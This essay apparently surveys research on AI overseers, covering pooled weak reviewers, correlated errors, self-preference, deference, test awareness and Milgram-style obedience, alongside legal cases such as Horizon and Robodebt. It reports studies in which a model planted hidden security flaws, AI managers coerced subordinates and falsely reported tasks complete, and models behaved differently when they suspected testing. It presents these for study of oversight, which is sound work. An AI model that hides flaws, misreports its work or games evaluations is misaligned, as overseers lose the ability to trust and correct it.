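Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to pool weaker, trusted models without asking them to agree on the right answer. The stronger system suggests several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One option is always a safe fallback, such as sending the claim to a caseworker. Each reviewer scores every action, and the method adds up how far the reviewers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback. The total, D, measures their combined concern. The office then takes the action with the highest value of

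U − λD,

where λ is the level of caution. If λ is zero, the reviewers have no influence. As λ rises, less concern is enough to block an action, and eventually the office always uses the fallback.

The method sets the level of caution, λ, by trial and error. The user chooses a target for the share of harmful actions, such as 5%. After each decision, the method subtracts the target from the harm (1 for a harmful action, 0 for a harmless one), multiplies the result by a fixed step size, and adds it to λ. With a step size of 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action, which steers the method towards one harmful action in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed the target, provided that the fallback is harmless, the reviewers score every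 other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and someone observes the harm.

They tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each: a thorough one, a medium one and a minimal one that served as the fallback. In about half the cases, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, each seeing only four other files from the project.

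| Policy | Used a solution with a planted flaw | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Pooled reviewers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Pooled reviewers, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the share of flawed solutions close to the 5% target and below the looser target. But most of the safety came from giving up the thorough solutions, and the reviewers' judgement contributed little. An office that ignored the reviewers, and used the thorough solution for a randomly chosen one in 11 problems and the minimal solution for the rest, would also have used a flawed solution 5% of the time. It would have solved about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the method. The reviewers seem to have been more useful in a second test, on a text adventure game. With a target of 15%, the method cut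 avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without lowering the player's score.

The proof also requires someone to find out whether each action was harmful, which is often the problem oversight was supposed to solve. The method can tolerate some noise and delay in these reports, so a successful appeal six months later would still count. But if the claimants from the clinic never appeal, the method will record their refusals as harmless and become slightly less cautious after each one. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, and a 5% target is inadequate when even one failure would be unacceptable.

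## What goes wrong when the overseer is itself an AI system

In Overman and Bayati's software test, the ten reviewers were copies of one AI model, made by the same company as the model they were reviewing. Few people would accept a financial audit with so little independence. AI overseers are still attractive, partly because they are cheap. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models write more than 12,000 rulings, reports and conference decisions, each based on a case file, for about $3,000 in fees, or 24 cents a case.

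AI overseers are also fast. A program that acts several times a minute can't wait for someone to read each request, and Claude Code's users had been approving nearly all of them anyway. Some work is also too difficult for the people available to check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models' mistakes become harder for people to spot as the models improve, so people may defer more to other models to do the checking.

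Developers now build teams of AI agents in which a manager agent reviews the others' work and can send it back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the evidence on whether this helps as contradictory. The paper cites one study in which teams without a manager did better, and another that found most breakdowns came more from unclear specifications and poor coordination than from too little supervision.

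### Shared mistakes

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate systems will agree most of the time whatever their mistakes are like. If each is right on 90% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still be both right or both wrong on 82% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, allows for this:

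(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two systems are each right on 90% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of claims. If the actual figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 55 claims in 1,000, compared with 10 if their mistakes were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues refined this into a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each system gives to every answer instead of only its top answer. If one system gives "grant" a 70% chance and the other gives it 60%, the observed agreement on that claim is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. A score of zero means two systems agree no more than independent systems with the same accuracy would, and a higher score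 means their mistakes overlap more.

The researchers then asked nine AI judges to mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the mark and the CAPA score. Much of that correlation reflects ability, since a good judge resembles a good model. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

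Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It also notes that part of the overlap found by such measures may reflect the questions more than any common defect in the models, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may choose them for that reason.

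Forecasting gives a newer figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters average their answers and each pair's errors have correlation r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more such models could never raise the figure above 1.3.

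The comparison with people is loose, because the human range comes from different research. Also, when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between their errors without showing that they share a flaw. This kind of luck matters less in judging a benefits claim. Still, an agency that bought three reviewing systems from three companies would be unwise to assume it had three independent opinions.

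Differences between systems also matter in training. Goel and colleagues found that when a larger model learned from the answers of a smaller supervisor, it improved more if the two had made different mistakes before the training.

### Judges that prefer their own work

An AI judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the usual statistic, how often a judge picks its own answer, cannot separate these two explanations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates them by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did.

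Hiding the authors' names, the obvious safeguard, made little difference, and the bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see who had written each text. The study therefore describes the bias more as a preference for a certain kind of output than as self-recognition. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives recognition a larger role, since judges favoured their own outputs more when they correctly identified them. Both could be true if the features that make a text attractive to a model also help the model recognise it. The same paper found that the bias persisted under detailed marking criteria and increased with the length of the answer. Longer answers are harder to evaluate, so a judge may rely on familiarity instead.

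Stopping a model from judging its own answers is not enough, because the medical judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no model marks its own work, but it still has to account for favouritism within model families and for the possibility that the family's answers really are better. In the benefits agency, a reviewing system from the same family as the claims system might approve a weak refusal because it would have written a similar one. A reviewer from another developer should reduce the problem, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest it could still favour a system that happened to reason similarly.

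An AI company faces the same difficulty when it uses its own models to measure its progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. Models that rate their own answers too highly may not also overstate their role when rating who led a piece of work. If they do, a steady bias would have inflated both figures, so it could not explain most of the rise, but a change in the rating model or its instructions might explain some of it. Outside researchers and a model from another developer could test this by rating a random sample of the same work.

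### Trusting what it is given

An AI overseer often works from reports by other software, and it can over-trust them much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each model also received notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, but others wrongly described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

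False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. A model can refute a false alarm by looking at the right line, but it can refute a false assurance only by searching the function and failing to find the check, and the assurance gives it little reason to search. In the benefits agency, a false note saying "all certificates verified" is therefore more dangerous than a false alarm.

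Warnings in the instructions did not reliably help. The best one, which presented the assurances as claims to be verified, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but failed when the researchers repeated the test on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

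Xie and colleagues tested a broader range of work. They had AI models play senior officials who make decisions using material prepared by others. As a judge, the model read arguments from real United States Supreme Court cases in which the researchers had inserted a false fact, such as the wrong outcome in a lower court. As a chair at an AI conference, it read a paper along with three vague reviews on one side and a detailed review on the other. As the chair of a British parliamentary committee, it wrote a report on evidence from witnesses who had each stated two limitations of their findings.

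| The AI model's role | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Repeated the false fact as true | 2.9% of rulings |
| Conference chair | Sided with the vague majority against the paper's real outcome | 20% to 71% of papers, depending on the model |
| Committee chair | Cited a finding without either of its limitations | 20% to 65% of citations, depending on the model |

The judges did well because they only had to look up the correct fact in the record. The committee chairs' failure would be easy to miss in an office. For example, a doctor might write, based on a short telephone call, that a claimant can probably do light work, while the summary that reaches the official says that she can do light work.

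The conference figures need more caution, because the real decision on a paper is not always the right one. When the models saw the paper without the reviews, they already disagreed with many of the real decisions. That disagreement accounts for all of Claude Opus 5's 20%. Across the eight models, the vague majority added about 17 points, and for GLM-5.3 it added 47.

When reminded to decide independently, the models followed the misleading majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%, but they also followed a well-argued majority less often, in 91% of cases instead of 99%.

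A second layer of AI added almost nothing. One agent, the area chair, recommended a conference decision, and another, the program chair, could overrule it. Without the reminder, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Both agents were the same model reading the same file, so the second was close to a copy of the first.

### Deferring to rank

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that status unrelated to the task influenced models less than it influences people, but that explicit authority did affect them. GPT-4.1-nano's deference rate was 76% between equals and 37% in the high-status condition. Telling a reviewing system that it is in charge might therefore make it firmer, but according to the study, it might also make the system resist correction when it is wrong.

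A study in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave chatbots paired roles, such as teacher and principal or lawyer and judge. According to Shafaqna's *AI chatbots mirror human power biases, study finds*, the chatbots in subordinate roles complied more readily with unsafe requests from an authority. Larger commercial models could partly suppress this tendency when told to, but smaller and open models mostly could not. These results suggest that an AI reviewer should not be told it works for the system it reviews.

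The largest test of this kind, reported in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, covers more than ten million medical decisions by language models, of which 11.7% were harmful. Models gave in most often when the instruction invoked authority or when someone else offered to take responsibility, both of which also matter in Milgram's experiments. But the differences between kinds of pressure were small, so authority accounts for only a little of the harm. In cases taken from real hospital discharges, safeguards reduced the share of harmful decisions from 46.6% to 24.5%.

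An AI overseer can also be persuaded. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) held 126,000 conversations with three recent reasoning models for *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* and found that classic techniques of human influence made the models more likely to comply. A reviewing system reads text written by the system it reviews, so a persuasive explanation can influence the reviewer as well as inform it.

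### Milgram's experiment with language models

Researchers have also given AI models the teacher's role. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open models on a machine with 12 buttons. A scripted experimenter answered refusals with up to five prods. The researchers ran 30 trials of each model in each of eight conditions, 2,640 in all.

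They report that most models "reached or approached" the last button, which describes each model's furthest run better than its typical one. By their published counts, 800 runs (30%) reached the last button, and three small models produced 615 of those. LFM2 reached it in 230 of its 240 runs, and Kimi-K2.5 never did. The models varied so widely that an average for "AI" means little, and an agency would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

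In the condition closest to Milgram's, 65 of 330 runs reached the last button. When the researchers deleted the models' comments from the session record, leaving only the words for "pressed" and "refused", the number rose to 105. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 0 to 18 of 30 runs. This may matter in practice because software that runs AI agents often shortens the record to save money, and a reviewer that can no longer see its earlier doubts may be more likely to continue.

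The models also had to begin each answer with a set word, and the software discarded any answer in the wrong format and asked again. Refusals seem to have broken this rule more often than agreements did, and some models that had tried to refuse complied when asked again. An agency could avoid this by treating an unreadable answer from its reviewing system as an objection.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues reported a much higher rate with leading models, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a Kimi model. CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* reports that 79% went to 450 volts. Asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. But when a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine it was human.

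That instruction makes the result hard to interpret. Psychology textbooks describe Milgram's experiment, and a model asked to imagine being a human participant may just do what the textbooks say participants did. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the purpose was imitation, and 75 of the 100 people simulated by an early model obeyed to the end. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) treats familiarity with the classic experiments as a form of contamination. It reports that models responded differently to Solomon Asch's conformity experiment when the experiment was named, though most of its other tests used only one model.

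The role-play results are still some evidence, however. A reviewing system in an office is also playing a role described in a paragraph of instructions, and it has no more direct experience of a claimant than of Milgram's learner. If a few sentences about rank change what a model does in a story, they may also change what it does at work. The Milgram tests can't show how often that would happen. The studies of code audits and committee reports are better for estimating a rate, because their models did the kind of work an overseer would do and the researchers could compare the output with the file.

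### An overseer that can tell when it is being tested

All these measurements depend on an AI overseer behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, but some models can tell, at least sometimes, that a situation is artificial. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put one AI agent in charge of another. Every non-Anthropic model tested escalated to threatening its subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Describing the agents as manager and subordinate rather than as peers led those models to coerce more. It also made models more likely to suspect a test.

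Those two effects are hard to separate. The models may have bullied their subordinates because they had power over them, or because they took the scene for fiction and played the part of a bad boss. The results could also understate how badly models behave, if models that suspect they are being tested behave better than they would in ordinary use.

The second possibility is more serious for an overseer. Suppose the benefits agency plants mistakes to measure its reviewing system's detection rate, and the system recognises half of them as tests. If it catches 95% of those and 60% of all other mistakes, the measured rate will be 77.5%, although the rate on real mistakes is only 60%. Invented mistakes may be easier to recognise and catch, so this gap can arise even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

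Real mistakes from past years, put back into ordinary files, would be harder to tell apart from current work than invented mistakes. The agency could also have experienced caseworkers re-decide, from the original documents, a random sample of the decisions that the reviewing system has already passed. The system has finished its review by then, so it cannot adjust its behaviour to the check unless it can predict which decisions will be sampled.

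## Who answers for a decision made on expert or algorithmic advice

Suppose the caseworkers' sample reveals a refusal that should never have been sent. The claimant has lived on borrowed money for five months and wants to know who will answer for the mistake. The official says that two AI systems agreed on the refusal. Her manager points out that she signed it. The supplier says that under its contract, the agency makes the final decision.

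The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum might be a court, a parliament or the actor's own manager. The actor has to explain and justify what she did, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may then face consequences.

Advice from a better-informed source can weaken every part of an official's accountability. The official can explain that the system is usually right, which may be a good reason for signing, but the claimant learns nothing from this about her own case. A tribunal that knows no more medicine than the official can't easily judge the recommendation either, and may also defer to it. The official also risks more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it, because most people would have followed it and she has nobody to share the blame with if she overrides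 it. This gives her a personal reason to defer even when her doubts are sound.

### How courts judge people who know more than they do

Judges and jurors often have to assess witnesses who know far more than they do. The best-known test for which experts a court should hear comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 United States Supreme Court case. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Published studies of patients had found no such effect, but the families had eight experts who relied on animal tests, chemical comparisons and a new analysis of the earlier data. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because the methods lacked the general acceptance among scientists required by a 1923 case about an early lie detector.

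The Supreme Court replaced that standard in federal courts. The trial judge now has to decide whether an expert's testimony rests on a reliable method and bears on the facts of the case. The justices suggested several questions:

- Can the theory be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does the technique give a wrong answer, and do any standards control its use?
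- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

A judge can ask all of these questions without knowing whether Bendectin causes birth defects, because they concern how the expert reached the answer. (The appeals court excluded the families' experts again when the case returned to it.) Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that trial judges would have to become amateur scientists. A 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues gives his worry some support. Most of the judges thought the questions useful, but only about one in 20 clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable, and about as few understood error rates.

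Evidence that passes the test still has to face cross-examination, which works best when the other side has its own expert to suggest questions. In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He had squared one in 8,543, the estimated chance of a single cot death, which assumes that the two deaths were independent. Shared genes or a shared home could make a second death much more likely. No statistician testified at the trial, and the defence did not discredit the figure. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, chiefly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in one of the boys, so the defence could not ask about them in cross-examination.

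A judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for American courts, reported in 1993 that most federal judges had never done so. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's view. The experts may simply have been right, but the judge's choice of expert may also settle the result in such cases, and the losing side has little chance to contest it.

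### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Whoever offers the evidence has to answer the *Daubert* questions. For computer records, English law instead puts the first burden on the person who doubts them, and this helped cause one of the worst miscarriages of justice in the country's history.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters ran most of these branches as independent businesses. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought more than 700 of these cases itself, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

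Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office argued for a change, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal. After the repeal, courts fell back on a presumption from the common law, under which they assume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

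In *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*, the barrister Paul Marshall traces the change to the false beliefs that an operator can usually see a computer error and that the operator's own input usually causes it. At the trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, the prosecution taunted her for failing to name a specific fault in her terminal, though she could see only that her accounts did not balance. The jury convicted her of theft, and it took ten years to establish that a bug was almost certainly to blame.

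A general assurance that the system was reliable would not have settled her case, even if it had been true. Suppose a network has 12,000 branches and a fault creates a false shortfall in one branch in 10,000 each month. The system is then right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts are equally rare, half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator will be false. A court sees only the branches where the books did not balance, so it needs to know how many of those imbalances the computer caused.

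The people best placed to object were those who knew about the faults. In the autumn of 2010, around the time of Misra's trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches. Notes of the discussion record a worry that if the bug became widely known, it could damage confidence in Horizon and affect current court cases. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer it had relied on as an expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. Meanwhile, the Post Office had dismissed the independent investigators it had hired and spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters in court, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* describes.

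Subpostmasters had objected from the start, but each had only one branch's accounts, and nobody could have proved the problem from those alone. They won in the High Court in 2019, after 555 of them had sued together and obtained Fujitsu's records of faults. Similarly, nobody in the benefits office would be able to detect the misread certificates from a single file.

Many faults left no useful trace, because subpostmasters made up the missing money themselves. When people pay for a computer's mistakes without reporting them, its record looks better than it is. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* reports a 2024 survey of 1,000 current subpostmasters, commissioned by the public inquiry into the scandal. Three-quarters had covered discrepancies with branch money or resolved them on their own since 2020, and 57% had experienced unexplained shortfalls.

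### Whether changing the presumption would help

The presumption still appears to be in force. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In early 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment requiring prosecutors to offer a "reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords in March that the minister seemed determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's record. Other speakers in the debate welcomed the minister's engagement but complained that the presumption would survive.

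Court rules may not be able to remove the presumption. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same reasoning applies to computers, the committee could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption. Most of *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* took effect on 5 October. Their changes to case management and trial procedure deal with matters such as sentencing and support for witnesses, and add no test of whether a computer works.

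Ministers' main objection to reform has been that almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, so having to prove its reliability would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence this common should not be above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Both have a point. A court does not need an engineer to prove that a phone recorded the time of a text message, but it might need one when the only evidence of a theft is a number a program calculated.

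Going back to section 69 might not be enough either. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* describes both section 69 and the presumption as outdated for AI systems whose outputs are estimates of probability. Such a system can work exactly as designed and still identify the wrong suspect. Convictions linked to Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon, also date from the years when section 69 was in force. The ministry also cautions, as Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports, that no rule of evidence can deal with a prosecutor who deliberately withholds material.

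Disclosure itself may soon depend on AI. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the Home Office describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise evidence, with the aim of using the summaries across all forces in 2027. An average fraud case contains over four million documents, too many for anyone to read. But if the software leaves out the record of a fault, the defence may never know to ask for it.

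Action against the people who ran the prosecutions has also been slow. The chair of the public inquiry had no adequate way to compel one former Post Office general counsel, who lives in Australia, to give oral evidence. A disciplinary tribunal has since certified that she has a case to answer for failing to co-operate. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges. That report could not appear before September 2026.

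### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The system averages her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight when she earned nothing. She receives a letter asking her to explain the difference, and if she can't find payslips that may be several years old, the agency raises a debt against her. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting the employer.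 Automation let the agency raise many more debts, partly because claimants now had to do that work.

In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not satisfy the law. The proposal sent to ministers a few months later did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. These rulings were neither binding nor published, and the department accepted them one at a time without appealing. An appeal could have produced a binding public judgment against the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials did not give a full account of the earlier legal advice. In 2018, an outside law firm advised that the practice was unlawful, and the department left the advice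 in draft.

The scheme continued until November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that it had no legal basis. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from roughly 430,000 people. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but he had no power to penalise those who had already left.

These officials protected a policy that promised large savings, and the computer let them apply it without a caseworker looking at each result. They were not deferring to a machine that knew more than they did, since anyone could have checked the division by 26, and this limits what Robodebt can show about highly capable AI. But it does show that an appeal system can correct hundreds of individual errors without anyone having to answer for their common cause.

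### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. Parents had to pay part of the cost. If they could not document a few hundred euros of that contribution, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. It pursued tens of thousands of families, and sometimes suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency because it suspected the agency.

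The authority also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection regulator later found this use discriminatory and unlawful. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who examined a high-scoring application were not told why it had scored highly. They could look for a fault in the application but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. The model was only one cause of the scandal. The parliamentary committee that investigated it in 2020 put most of the blame on a harsh law and how officials and judges applied it.

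In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one large group of parents, and an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards them and should pay compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment, so a lower court that disagreed could expect to be overturned. The highest court later acknowledged that it should have changed its position sooner.

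The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister's party won, and he returned to office. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which came out of public money.

In Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch case, competent people saw the problem years before it ended. Most lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because their warnings went to people who were free to ignore them. The accused had to prove a negative with records that someone else held or that no longer existed. To avoid this, an organisation could give its internal lawyers or ombudsman the power to suspend a system until someone outside the chain of command has answered their objection in writing.

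### Judges who went back to their old habits

Officials sometimes disregard a computer's advice. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release without a cash payment the default for those at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges at first substantially changed how they set bail, but released only slightly more people. Over the next few years, they gradually returned towards their earlier habits, and most of the effect disappeared.

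Automation bias would predict the opposite, since judges had years to grow comfortable with the score. Accountability may explain part of the difference. Kentucky elects its judges, and if a released defendant commits a serious crime, the newspapers will name the judge. But nobody can show that a person held in jail would have been harmless outside. A judge therefore has more to fear from releasing someone dangerous than from jailing someone harmless, and a low risk score offers little protection from blame. The benefits official has more reason to follow the system if her managers question her only when she overrides it.

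Stevenson's study does not show whether the judges were wrong to ignore the scores. They may have known things about a defendant that the score left out, or they may have disagreed with its purpose. In later work on Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, but many judges also think they are less to blame. A judge who overrides a score for that reason has made a moral choice that a measure of predictive accuracy would count as an error.

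A defendant can have trouble contesting a score that the judge takes seriously. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that he could not examine the workings of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in his sentencing, because its maker treated them as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the tool but said that the score must not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning about the tool's limitations. Such a warning may change little, since an on-screen reminder to verify had no detectable effect in Skitka's experiments.

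### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

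Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could claim that a person made the decision even if an official signs every refusal unread. European regulators rejected this reading in guidance, which says that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and that their review must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't always escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. But a claimant who suspects that nobody read her file would find it hard to prove.

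The EU's AI Act instead requires oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation using a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

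The Act classes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so an agency like the one in the example would have to comply. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 covers much of what an overseer needs, but it does not require anyone to measure whether she catches mistakes. An agency could train its officials and give them an override button, and they might still catch almost no mistakes. The Act also does not settle who is liable when oversight fails. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, asks whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician who accepted a wrong diagnosis should answer for it, and finds that the Act leaves the question open. The European Commission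 abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised directive on defective products will apply to software from December 2026, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help someone who lost a benefit.

Software suppliers try to limit their liability by contract. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby quotes a security company's terms, which provide its software "as-is" and without any warranty. He finds it incredible that courts should presume software reliable when its makers refuse to vouch for it.

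### Whether a human overseer makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons shown by experiments on automation bias. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. A legislature that would never let an unreliable program refuse benefits might agree if an official will review each refusal. If the official can't catch the errors, the public has accepted the program because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

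Green would therefore make an agency justify using the system at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the justification and evidence before the agency began using the system. Robodebt might not have passed this review, because the department would have had to defend averaging in public. It is less clear that the review would have stopped Horizon, since the Post Office would probably have offered the same assurances it gave the courts.

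Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They point out that a person in an automated process can not only correct errors but also give reasons, treat the claimant with respect or slow the process down. A claimant may reasonably want to speak to someone who can understand an unusual story, even if that person's overrides don't improve accuracy on average. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't answer Green's second argument. An agency that employs officials to explain decisions should not tell the legislature that those officials are there to catch mistakes.

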